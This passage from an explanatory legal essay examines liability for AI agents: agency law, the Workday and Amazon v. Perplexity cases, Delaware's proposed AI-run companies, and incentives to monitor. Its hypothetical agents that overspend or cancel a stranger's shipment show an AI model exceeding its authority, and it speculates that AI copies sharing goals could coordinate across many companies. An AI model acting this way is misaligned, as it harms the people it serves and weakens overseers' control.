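On that view, the user owes $290 for the printer whatever the shop believed. Under apparent authority, she owes it only if the shop's belief was reasonable. The difference matters mainly for absurd orders. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite another scholar's warning that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria could hardly believe that a customer in a small flat wanted them, so apparent authority would fail. Ordinary contract law might also protect the customer, because a seller generally cannot enforce an order it knows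 to be a mistake.

The model law also has a rule on errors, but it fits AI agents badly. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct it, provided they report it promptly and have not used the goods. The rule covers the individual's own errors, and it is unclear whether an AI agent's error counts as one. Most online shops also show a review page before payment, and an AI agent that clicks through it has arguably used up the user's chance to correct the order.

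### Workday as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. But the federal discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents, so the case depended on whether Workday could be an agent. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint and let him file another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting him. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, calls the brief's position novel.

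In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Her reasoning depends on how much of the decision the software makes, so a company that supplies a spreadsheet does not become the agent of every employer that sorts applicants with it.

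The possible legal agent in this case is Workday, not its software. That status would burden the company because rejected applicants could sue it directly, alongside the employers. Uber, by contrast, chose to become the agent of its British drivers outside London because this reduced the tax on each fare.

The ruling is weak on control. An agent at common law works under the principal's control, but employers do not direct how Workday's software scores people, and Workday knows far more about the scoring than they do. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that Lin's 2024 reasoning already solves this problem and calls the solution "Functional Control Inversion". An appeals court might instead hold that a company cannot be the agent of customers who have so little say in its methods.

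In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. On 6 March 2026 she refused to dismiss the age claims but dismissed the claims under California law and the federal disability law (MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026)). Three weeks later Workday sought permission for an early appeal, and the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint. According to HR Dive (2026), they alleged that Workday controls its tools from its California headquarters and that the tools use data such as employment gaps and medical leave.

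The California claims survived on the second attempt, when Lin ruled on 22 June that the alleged link to the state was strong enough (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). All of these rulings concern whether the claims can proceed. No court has yet decided that Workday was in fact an agent or that its tools discriminated.

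### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping assistant

In the case Baker McKenzie described, Amazon sued over an AI agent that shopped in Amazon customers' accounts. Amazon won an order that was later put on hold, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the assistant shops:

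1. The browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction about what to do on the page.
4. The assistant carries it out in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity had also declined to identify its assistant in the "user-agent string", a line of text that shows a website which software is visiting, so Amazon could not easily recognise and block it.

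Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a helpful precedent for Amazon, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can shut out another company even when users have shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning and barred the assistant from Amazon. The judge thought it a close question but decided that the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

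The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in August without choosing between the customer's permission and Amazon's refusal. The hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the visitor was the customer, who had permission, and the assistant did not need to inherit any. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

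The ruling did not require the assistant to identify itself, but it also did not give AI agents a right to shop anonymously. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), so Amazon could ban AI agents in those terms and pursue customers who break the ban. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, thinks this leaves users exposed, since people rarely check whether a website's terms allow the software they are using.

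Riedl and Desai want AI agents to disclose whom they act for, as agency law encourages human agents to do. This would not settle Amazon's complaint, because Amazon already knows who its customer is and wants to know whether a person or a program is doing the shopping.

The decision is also narrow because the result could differ for an AI agent that logs in from its developer's own servers, or for one over which the developer has more control (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including accident law.

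On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), and on 10 September the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon was back in court, alleging that what Perplexity's servers did was inconsistent with something the company had told the appeal judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so new facts about them could change the outcome. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its store.

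### Employee or independent contractor?

An agent's contract binds the principal whether the agent is an employee or an independent contractor, but the principal is generally vicariously liable only for accidents that employees cause. It has to pay for harm that a contractor causes only in special cases, such as when it ordered the harmful act, chose the contractor carelessly or hired them for unusually dangerous work. Courts could therefore use the common-law test for whether a courier is an employee to decide whether a shop has to pay when its AI agent cancels a stranger's shipment.

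The test gives no clear answer. The shop can instruct the AI agent at any hour, change its rules, inspect its work and switch it off. These powers resemble an employer's, even if the shop never uses them. But the shop typically sets only a goal, and the developer trained the AI agent, decides how it works and updates it. The shop pays a fee for the service, as it would pay a freight broker.

Treating someone as a contractor also assumes that they can pay for the harm they cause. In *Quarman v Burnett*, the stranger could claim from the carriage driver's master, a stable owner with a business and horses. An AI agent has no assets to pay a claim. The table uses the example of $2,000 worth of spoiled fish and assumes that a careful person would have avoided the mistaken cancellation.

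| How a court treats the AI agent | What the shop owes | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| As the shop's employee | $2,000 | Nothing, unless it was careless too |
| As an independent contractor itself | Nothing, unless the shop was careless | Nothing, unless it was careless |
| As the employee of the developer, which is the shop's independent contractor | Nothing, unless the shop was careless | $2,000 |

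Treating the AI agent as the contractor is the worst result for the stranger, who may recover nothing. Treating the developer as the contractor fits existing law better, because the developer is a company that chose to sell a service and can buy insurance. It also matches *Mobley*, where the possible agent is the company, not its software. This approach fits less well when the deployer has rewritten the AI agent's instructions or runs a free model on its own computers and has no contract with a developer.

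An employer is liable when an employee has been careless, but an AI agent cannot be careless in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty. To apply the employment rule to AI agents, a court would need another way to judge what the agent did.

### What developers would have to build

In a 2020 article, Anat Lior proposed applying the employment rule to AI through an "AI Respondeat Superior Analogy", named after the Latin term for an employer's liability. The people or companies behind an AI system would be strictly liable for the harm it causes. The rule prescribes no particular design, but it would give a company a reason to add any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to insure against the remaining harm. Its main attraction is that a shop could no longer reduce its liability to third parties by replacing a clerk with software.

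In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge them and the people responsible for them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Otherwise a company could escape laws that require intent by having software do the work. They would expect developers to take reasonable steps against known risks, such as defamatory statements, and to update those safeguards.

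The result depends on whose conduct a court judges. If it compares the AI agent with a careful clerk, cancelling the wrong shipment falls below that standard and the stranger gets paid. If it compares the developer with a careful developer, the claim is again ordinary negligence, and the stranger may get nothing.

Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais and Stanford fellow John Nay would keep intent in the law but attribute it to people. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five factors Gervais and Nay would use to decide whether to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence in pursuing a goal, whether its design invites trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it operates. A person or company would still be responsible. No court has adopted the factors, and some fit poorly with the goal of attributing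 intent to people. For example, an agent's behaviour may be hard to explain because of poor design rather than anyone's intention.

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to manage software through the penalties used to discipline people. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another's. A payment API with a $200 cap would have stopped the printer purchase, however badly the AI agent had misread its instructions. They would also train AI agents to put the user's interests first, and have them explain their plans before acting so the user can catch mistakes.

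Limits of this kind are more reliable than training a model to behave well, but they only work where the AI agent has to use the API. Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon by reading screenshots of pages made for people. A cap at the payment stage would still have limited what it could spend there, but nothing in Amazon's API could have stopped it from visiting. A developer that earns commissions also has little reason to train its AI agent to ignore them unless the law requires it to.

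That conflict of interest is central to *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, which argues that the comparison with human agents breaks down. A human agent normally has one principal for a given job. An AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built a product on it and the user. Safety rules also have to override the user, because an AI agent loyal only to the user would help with fraud. In the paper's example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new writers to publishers. LitAI could steer the writers towards publishers that pay it, and use its terms of service to limit its duties to the writers. California licenses talent agents partly to prevent such conflicts, but nobody licenses AI agents that manage email or sales.

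Cheong and co-authors also reject Lior's analogy, because an employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the job. Judges decide that partly by looking at human failings. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship flooded a dry dock, and the court held the government liable. An AI agent does not get drunk or run private errands, so there is little basis for saying that it acted outside the scope of its job. Cheong and co-authors conclude that the provider should be liable for everything its AI agent does, which is stricter than the employment rule. They warn that providers may respond by deleting logs or dividing a system among several companies, and that approval screens can shift responsibility for a provider's mistake to the user. On their account, developers need to keep records of the instructions that steered the AI agent, including hidden ones,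 because an outsider cannot otherwise tell a careless failure from a deliberate trade-off.

In a forthcoming article that The Regulatory Review summarises, Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals" because they influence an AI agent that appears to work only for its user. She would extend duties such as loyalty to them.

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) goes furthest in treating AI systems as something like agents in their own right, proposing to place legal duties directly on them without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers of AI agents for high-stakes work would have to build them to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would help the principal. The AI agents would identify the relevant law, track changes to it and ask for help in difficult cases. Human agents already face a similar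 limit, because a principal cannot authorise a crime.

The Amazon case shows how hard this could be. A court barred Perplexity's assistant on 9 March 2026, and an appeal court suspended the order days later and cancelled it in August. Even an excellent legal reasoner could not have given a stable answer about whether to shop there. The proposal is better suited to plain crimes such as fraud, which a capable model can usually recognise, and would do little about honest mistakes such as the cancelled shipment. The stranger also cannot collect anything from an AI agent that breaks its duty, so someone with money still has to be liable.

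## The AI agent as a legal person: Delaware's proposed AI company

An injured person could collect money from an AI agent if the agent ran a company with assets of its own. Companies are already legal persons, and Delaware is considering a new type, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), in which an AI agent would replace the human managers.

Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, and the local news site Spotlight Delaware reported that someone would likely do so in 2027.

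AI agents already manage some businesses informally. At Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that such activity will spread regardless of the law, and that a recognised legal form would make it traceable and give injured people someone to sue. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

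### Who owns an AIC and who runs it

An AIC has exactly one owner, called its "member" in the draft. The owner can be a person or a Delaware company. During the trial period only organisations can apply, so an individual would first have to set up one, such as a limited liability company (LLC).

One AIC cannot own another. This prevents a chain of AI-run companies with no person or ordinary company at the top. The rule does not stop an ordinary company from owning several AICs.

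The legal person is the company, not the AI agent that manages it. The agent owns nothing and has to record every action it takes. The company's owner chooses the agent, can retrain it and can rewrite the operating agreement it has to follow. The owner can also change the company's stated purpose, read all its records, take out profits and close it down.

The principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. But under the June text, only the owner can sue to enforce the company's rights.

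### How much money it must hold

Owners of an AIC would have limited liability, which means that they can lose what they put into the company but do not have to pay its other debts. In return, the owner has to keep the company "adequately capitalized". The test has five parts:

- the company can continue as a going concern;
- it has enough capital for the businesses it is in;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due;
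- its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible ones such as pending lawsuits, plus a minimum amount;
- its cash, or investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals that minimum.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives neither a figure nor a method for choosing one. Suppose she sets it at $100,000. An AIC has $150,000 in cash and $400,000 of stock, owes suppliers $380,000 and faces a lawsuit that could cost $60,000. It passes the test because its $550,000 in assets exceeds the required $540,000, which is the sum of the debt, the possible lawsuit cost and the minimum. The owner could take out slightly less than $10,000 and the company would still pass.

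Suppose the AI agent's mistake burns down a neighbour's warehouse and the company owes $5 million. The owner must add whatever capital the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the owner pay in nearly $5 million, leaving little of its limited liability. Yet another clause protects the owner from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC to an ordinary LLC, so the drafters presumably did not intend the duty to be unlimited, but the text does not resolve the conflict.

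The law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would shield its owner as intended, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Jenkins, a corporate lawyer, also asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

### What the AI agent knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under Section 81-103 of the draft, a court would presume that the AI agent and its company knew any fact that the agent held or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

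In the earlier example, an AI agent cancels a stranger's shipment and $2,000 worth of fish spoils. If an AIC's agent did this and could have worked out from the booking that the shipment belonged to someone else, the court would presume that the agent knew this and meant the fish to spoil. The stranger would not have to explain how the AI system worked or prove that anyone had been careless. Nay and Daniel Gervais have also proposed a five-factor test for AI intent, but the draft's rule is much simpler to apply.

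The rule may be too harsh on the company. A clerk who misread a booking number would only have been careless, but the rule would presume that the AI agent spoiled the fish knowingly and on purpose. The rule also covers whatever a capable model could derive, which might be almost anything given enough time. The company could presumably try to rebut the presumptions, though the draft does not explain how. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured intended, so an insurer might also use the presumption as a reason not to pay.

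The presumptions do not apply to the owner. An AIC could therefore be liable for a deliberate fraud while its owner paid nothing, unless the owner had used the company to commit it.

### If the owner steps in

In the platform cases, control usually created obligations, so companies had a reason to direct people less. The Delaware draft largely removes this connection, because none of its clauses takes away the owner's protection if the owner intervenes in management.

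The owner's protection depends instead on the company's capital. If the company was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, an injured person cannot hold the owner liable just because the company was the owner's instrument, or because agency law would treat the company as acting for the owner. That would rule out the claim, discussed in the previous section, that an AI agent is like an employee of the business it works for. Delaware's limited partnership law is stricter, since an investor who helps run the business can become liable to people who reasonably mistook that investor for a full partner.

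The owner remains responsible for its own conduct, and several other clauses limit the protection.

| What the owner does | Effect on its liability |
|---|---|
| Retrains the AI agent or changes its instructions | Protection continues, but the owner can be liable for its own carelessness |
| Runs the business while there is no AI manager | The same |
| Orders an act it should know is illegal | Liable, even if the company has enough capital |
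| Allows business it should know is outside the company's stated purpose | Liable, even if the company has enough capital |
| Lets the company fall below the capital test | Loses the protection against agency claims and owes the missing capital |

The draft's definition of "willful violation of law" includes violations that the owner should have recognised. This is a stricter standard than the "deliberate crime" described in some news reports.

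When an AIC has no AI manager, the owner must run the business personally and has 30 days to appoint a new one, after which a court can dissolve the company. At other times the owner's power to intervene is less clear. The draft gives management to the AI agent, does not let the operating agreement change this, and gives the owner no general right to veto a transaction. An owner who dislikes a deal would have to change the agent's instructions or training, or replace the agent.

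Protecting owners who intervene has a safety advantage because it doesn't reward them for ignoring problems. An owner who spots a dangerous pattern in the records can fix it without becoming liable for everything the company has done. But the same rule lets an owner closely direct a company and take its profits while an injured person can claim only the company's own money. Amazon's use of small delivery partners can have a similar effect.

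The company must also reimburse its owner for most legal costs and judgments that arise from owning it. That money comes from the same funds that injured people would claim.

### The 30-month trial

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months of registering. The sandbox would exclude banking.

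A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two members, and the governor would appoint four. The other members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission. Nobody could appeal its decisions in court. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would hear disputes over AIC transactions, and appeals from it go to the Chief Justice's court.

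Applicants can ask for exemptions from any Delaware law, regulation or licence except criminal and consumer-protection law, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that studied the idea, told Spotlight Delaware that he would not know which exemptions companies want until they apply.

An AIC may test its business only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. Before dealing with an organisation, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the test is temporary, that its owner has limited liability and that the state does not endorse it. A counterparty that goes ahead agrees that disputes can be brought only in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries. The owner of the spoiled fish would not receive this notice, because it had no dealings with the AIC.

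The Secretary of State can suspend a company immediately and order it to dissolve if she reasonably believes it is breaking the law or harming residents. Applicants must swear they can shut down their AI agent.

Companies must also keep all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs for at least two years after their test ends. This is much better evidence than users of consumer AI agents can usually count on. However, some people would have three years to bring a claim after a dissolved company published a notice inviting claims, so the company could lawfully delete the records before their time ran out.

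The timetable casts doubt on Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's claim that the trial would leave legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate". The committee's final report is due six months after the last test ends, and the whole act expires 36 months after it becomes law. If the trial began six months after enactment, which the draft allows, and tests ran to the end of the trial, legislators would have to extend the act before they saw the report, or the duty to publish it would expire with the act.

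### Objections to the proposal

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) objects that the proposal's two public advocates have a stake in it. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership that is developing the framework. The draft gives Norm Ai no official role, and the company's knowledge of AI compliance is useful. But the rules Nay has helped to present would require companies to document everything an AI agent does, which would make them natural customers for compliance software.

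Delaware also has a financial interest. Corporate taxes and fees provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The trial itself would earn very little, since raising the existing $2 billion by 1 per cent would take 20,000 AICs. She wants to move AICs into ordinary state law if the test succeeds, and the larger revenue would come then.

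Secrecy may be a more serious problem. Quinn points out that many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers applications, and complaints would also stay out of the public record. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since applications will contain trade secrets. But a business deciding whether to trust an AIC could not look up earlier complaints about it, and outside researchers would depend on whatever the committee chose to publish, with interim reports being optional.

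On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

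Zeberkiewicz justifies the shield as a reason for companies to join the trial. That justification is weak on its own, since an ordinary Delaware LLC already protects its owners and has no minimum capital. An AIC adds exemptions from other rules and firmer protection against agency claims. Some companies may decide that these benefits don't justify the capital, records and supervision an AIC requires, and keep using an LLC with a human manager on paper and an AI agent doing the work.

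### Cheap copies and shared models

The capital test applies to each AIC separately. In a November 2026 paper, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this is a basic weakness in limited liability for AI companies, because an owner can split a business into many companies at almost no cost when software does the work (abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

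For example, suppose a business uses 100 AI agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 million accident. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If one company with $10 million runs them all, it can pay for almost every accident. If the owner divides the business into 100 companies with $100,000 each, the total capital is the same, but the victim of each accident can recover only $100,000.

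The split also weakens the owner's incentive to be careful. A safeguard that costs $3,000 per agent is worth buying if it halves the risk, because that prevents $5,000 of expected harm. The single company would save the full $5,000 in damages, but the owner of the 100 small companies would save only $500 per agent and would skip the safeguard.

Taxi owners used this method long before AI. In the New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), an injured pedestrian alleged that one man controlled ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. The court refused to hold the owner liable on those facts alone and left it to the legislature to raise the minimum. A taxi owner had to buy cars for each company, whereas an AI agent needs only another copy of the software.

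Delaware's draft has some defences against splitting. Each company needs enough capital for its particular business, and each new product needs a separate application, so the committee would notice 100 identical ones. But the draft neither limits the number of AICs an owner can have nor combines their liabilities, and the committee's scrutiny ends with the trial. If courts enforced the duty to add capital literally, splitting would achieve little because the owner would have to replenish each company's capital. If they read that duty narrowly, Zucca's argument would apply almost in full.

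His argument about shared models is harder to answer. Suppose 1,000 AICs each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, an insurer can plan for about ten a year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail only when the model fails, the average is still ten a year, but most years have no failures and an occasional bad year has 1,000. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

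The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared failure, but Zucca calculates that current law makes it bear only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5 per cent of the risk so that it has reason to check them. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all the loss that its customers cannot pay, and the full harm from defects if nobody can observe its safety work.

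Stricter capital rules of the usual kind would not solve this. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years, a standard that doesn't cover a model defect with a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. Preventing that defect would be worth up to $2 million a year, but companies would gain almost nothing under the rule by preventing it.

Zucca would combine the liabilities of companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover those claims. Combining liabilities looks practical, and Delaware could add it to the draft in a sentence or two. Requiring developers to hold capital is harder, because a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who uses it and earns nothing from many of its users. The size of the problem is also uncertain, because Zucca's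 results come from economic theory and no AIC exists to test them. AI agents built on one model have different instructions and tools, so their failures will only partly overlap.

### The case for AI corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) starts from a different problem. People who want to sue need to know which AI agent harmed them, but an agent has no body, and copies of it can multiply or disappear. The paper proposes "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run.

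An A-corp would solve what Arbel and co-authors call the thin identity problem by tying each AI action to a human owner. The thick identity problem is how to sort AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, which the law can then influence through incentives. They think this sorting would happen by itself, because A-corps would own the resources that AI systems need, and a system in control of one would share that control only with systems that had the same goals. Over time the surviving A-corps would behave like coherent organisations that try to avoid paying damages.

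Delaware's draft would help with thin identity, but imperfectly. Each AIC would have to name its owner publicly, but the owner could be an LLC, and Delaware does not require LLCs to name their owners in public filings. The committee would collect the owner's contact details, but those records would be confidential.

The thick identity argument is more speculative, and both of Zucca's concerns weaken it. A lawsuit deters an A-corp only if losing its assets hurts the AI systems that run it, and they lose little if they can continue the same work through another company. If AI systems cooperate with others that share their goals, copies of one model might also cooperate across hundreds of A-corps. The law would then treat what is, for practical purposes, one actor as hundreds of separate companies. Combining the liabilities of companies with a common owner would not help if the copies worked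 for different owners.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors, defends a more flexible approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons, not as a fact about an entity's inner nature. Lawmakers could therefore grant some parts of the bundle and withhold others without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. Maritime law already does something similar. A creditor can sue a ship itself and have a court seize and sell it, which is useful when the owner is abroad, but this does not give the ship other parts of the bundle, such as the right to vote.

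This view doesn't identify which parts of the bundle to grant, but Zucca's analysis gives a reason to separate legal identity from limited liability. The ability to own property, keep records and be sued helps an injured person find someone to claim from, while the owner's limited liability reduces what that person can collect. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the AIC mostly on grounds of traceability and accountability, which support giving it a legal identity but not limiting its owner's liability. Delaware could test legal identity without limited liability, though Zeberkiewicz's comments suggest that few companies would volunteer.

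### Laws against AI personhood

Hoel and Aguirre make the opposing case in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), and several states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a legal person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws were partly a response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and animals, so legislators were not thinking mainly about who pays for accidents.

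Europe had the same argument after the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the European Commission did not propose it. The EU's product liability directive makes manufacturers responsible instead.

The American bans may not affect an AIC. The legal person in Delaware's draft is a company, and states routinely recognise companies formed elsewhere. An AIC could argue in Idaho that nobody had granted personhood to its AI agent, which only manages the business, as a human director would. The draft complicates this argument slightly because it defines "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to an AIC's manager.

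An Ohio bill, House Bill 469 (2025), comes much closer to prohibiting the Delaware model. Besides denying AI systems legal personhood, it would bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But it is unclear whether the bill could stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in Ohio, because courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management.

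A ban on AI managers would also be easy to get around. An owner could appoint a human manager who approves whatever the AI agent recommends, and run the business through an ordinary LLC with very little money. The LLC would not have to hold a minimum amount of capital or record what the AI agent did, so an injured stranger could be worse off than if the business were an AIC.

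## What the platform cases predict for developers of AI agents

In each of the five platform cases, the legal outcome depended on a specific factor, such as control over the work or the share of time spent on jobs. Companies changed the part of the product or contract related to that factor and often kept the rest of the business as it was.

| Case | Rule | What the rule measured | What companies changed | What happened to monitoring |
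|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | ABC test, then Proposition 22 | Control and the company's usual business; later, freedom over hours, refusals and rival apps | Uber let drivers see destinations and set fares, then restricted or withdrew this | Uber stopped penalising refusals, then began counting them again |
| Britain | Worker status | Control over drivers; riders' duty to work in person | Uber guaranteed pay for engaged time; Deliveroo let riders send substitutes | Deliveroo left substitutes unchecked, then added registration and face checks |
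| Spain | Presumption of employment | Whether the company organises and directs the work, including by algorithm | Glovo allowed free log-in and price changes, then hired its riders | Glovo's scores stopped deciding who got shifts; couriers employed elsewhere reported closer surveillance |
| New York and Seattle | Minimum pay | Share of logged-in time spent on jobs in New York; engaged time in Seattle | Lockouts and shifts in New York; higher fees and later tip prompts in both cities | New York apps restricted log-ins much more tightly |
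| FedEx and Amazon | Right to control, then the joint-employer rule | Control over how drivers work; direct control over pay, dismissal and similar terms | Small firms became the drivers' employers | Amazon tracked routes and added cameras and scores |

Companies tended to monitor less where monitoring counted as evidence of control and they could run the service without it. They monitored more when control carried less legal risk, either because they had already hired the couriers or because another firm was the employer. Deliveroo is an exception, since the government's concern about illegal working pushed it to check riders who were still self-employed.

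These cases are well documented because companies changed something, so they can't show how often a new rule has no effect. Lyft, for example, was subject to the same California law as Uber but made no comparable redesign.

The pattern is a concern for AI agents because a company that records and reviews what its agent does may find a fault before it causes an accident. If the same records make the company easier to sue, it has a reason not to keep them.

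### When monitoring pays

In this invented example, an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1,000,000 of harm to a stranger. Monitoring costs the company that runs it $6,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The monitoring is worth doing because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year.

In the table, q is the probability that the stranger can win compensation from a company that did not monitor, and K is the company's capital.

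| Rule | Yearly cost with monitoring | Yearly cost without | When the company monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company always pays | $16,000 | $20,000 | Always |
| Monitoring makes liability certain | $16,000 | $20,000 × q | If q is above 0.8 |
| A company that monitors owes nothing | $6,000 | $20,000 × q | If q is above 0.3 |
| The company always pays, but can lose only its capital | $6,000 + 1% of K | 2% of K | If K is above $600,000 |

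A company that always pays will monitor, because $6,000 plus 1 per cent of $1,000,000 is less than 2 per cent of $1,000,000.

The result changes if the company's own logs prove the case. At a q of 0.5, not monitoring costs the company $10,000 a year, so it saves $6,000 by keeping no logs. Accidents then happen twice as often, and strangers bear an average of $10,000 a year in uncompensated losses.

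Larger damages may not solve this. At a q of 0.6, the company would start monitoring if damages exceeded three times the harm. At 0.5 or below, no amount is enough, because monitoring halves the number of accidents but at least doubles the chance of paying for each one. Cheaper monitoring has a limited effect for the same reason, since even free monitoring would leave the company worse off whenever q was below 0.5.

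Limited liability also weakens the incentive to monitor, which is Zucca's objection to splitting a business into many small companies. The two problems make each other worse. If monitoring makes liability certain and q is 0.9, monitoring is worth its cost only if the company has more than $750,000 of capital.

The model leaves out reputation, insurance and damage the agent does to the company itself, all of which can make monitoring worthwhile even without a lawsuit.

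### Liability that discourages monitoring

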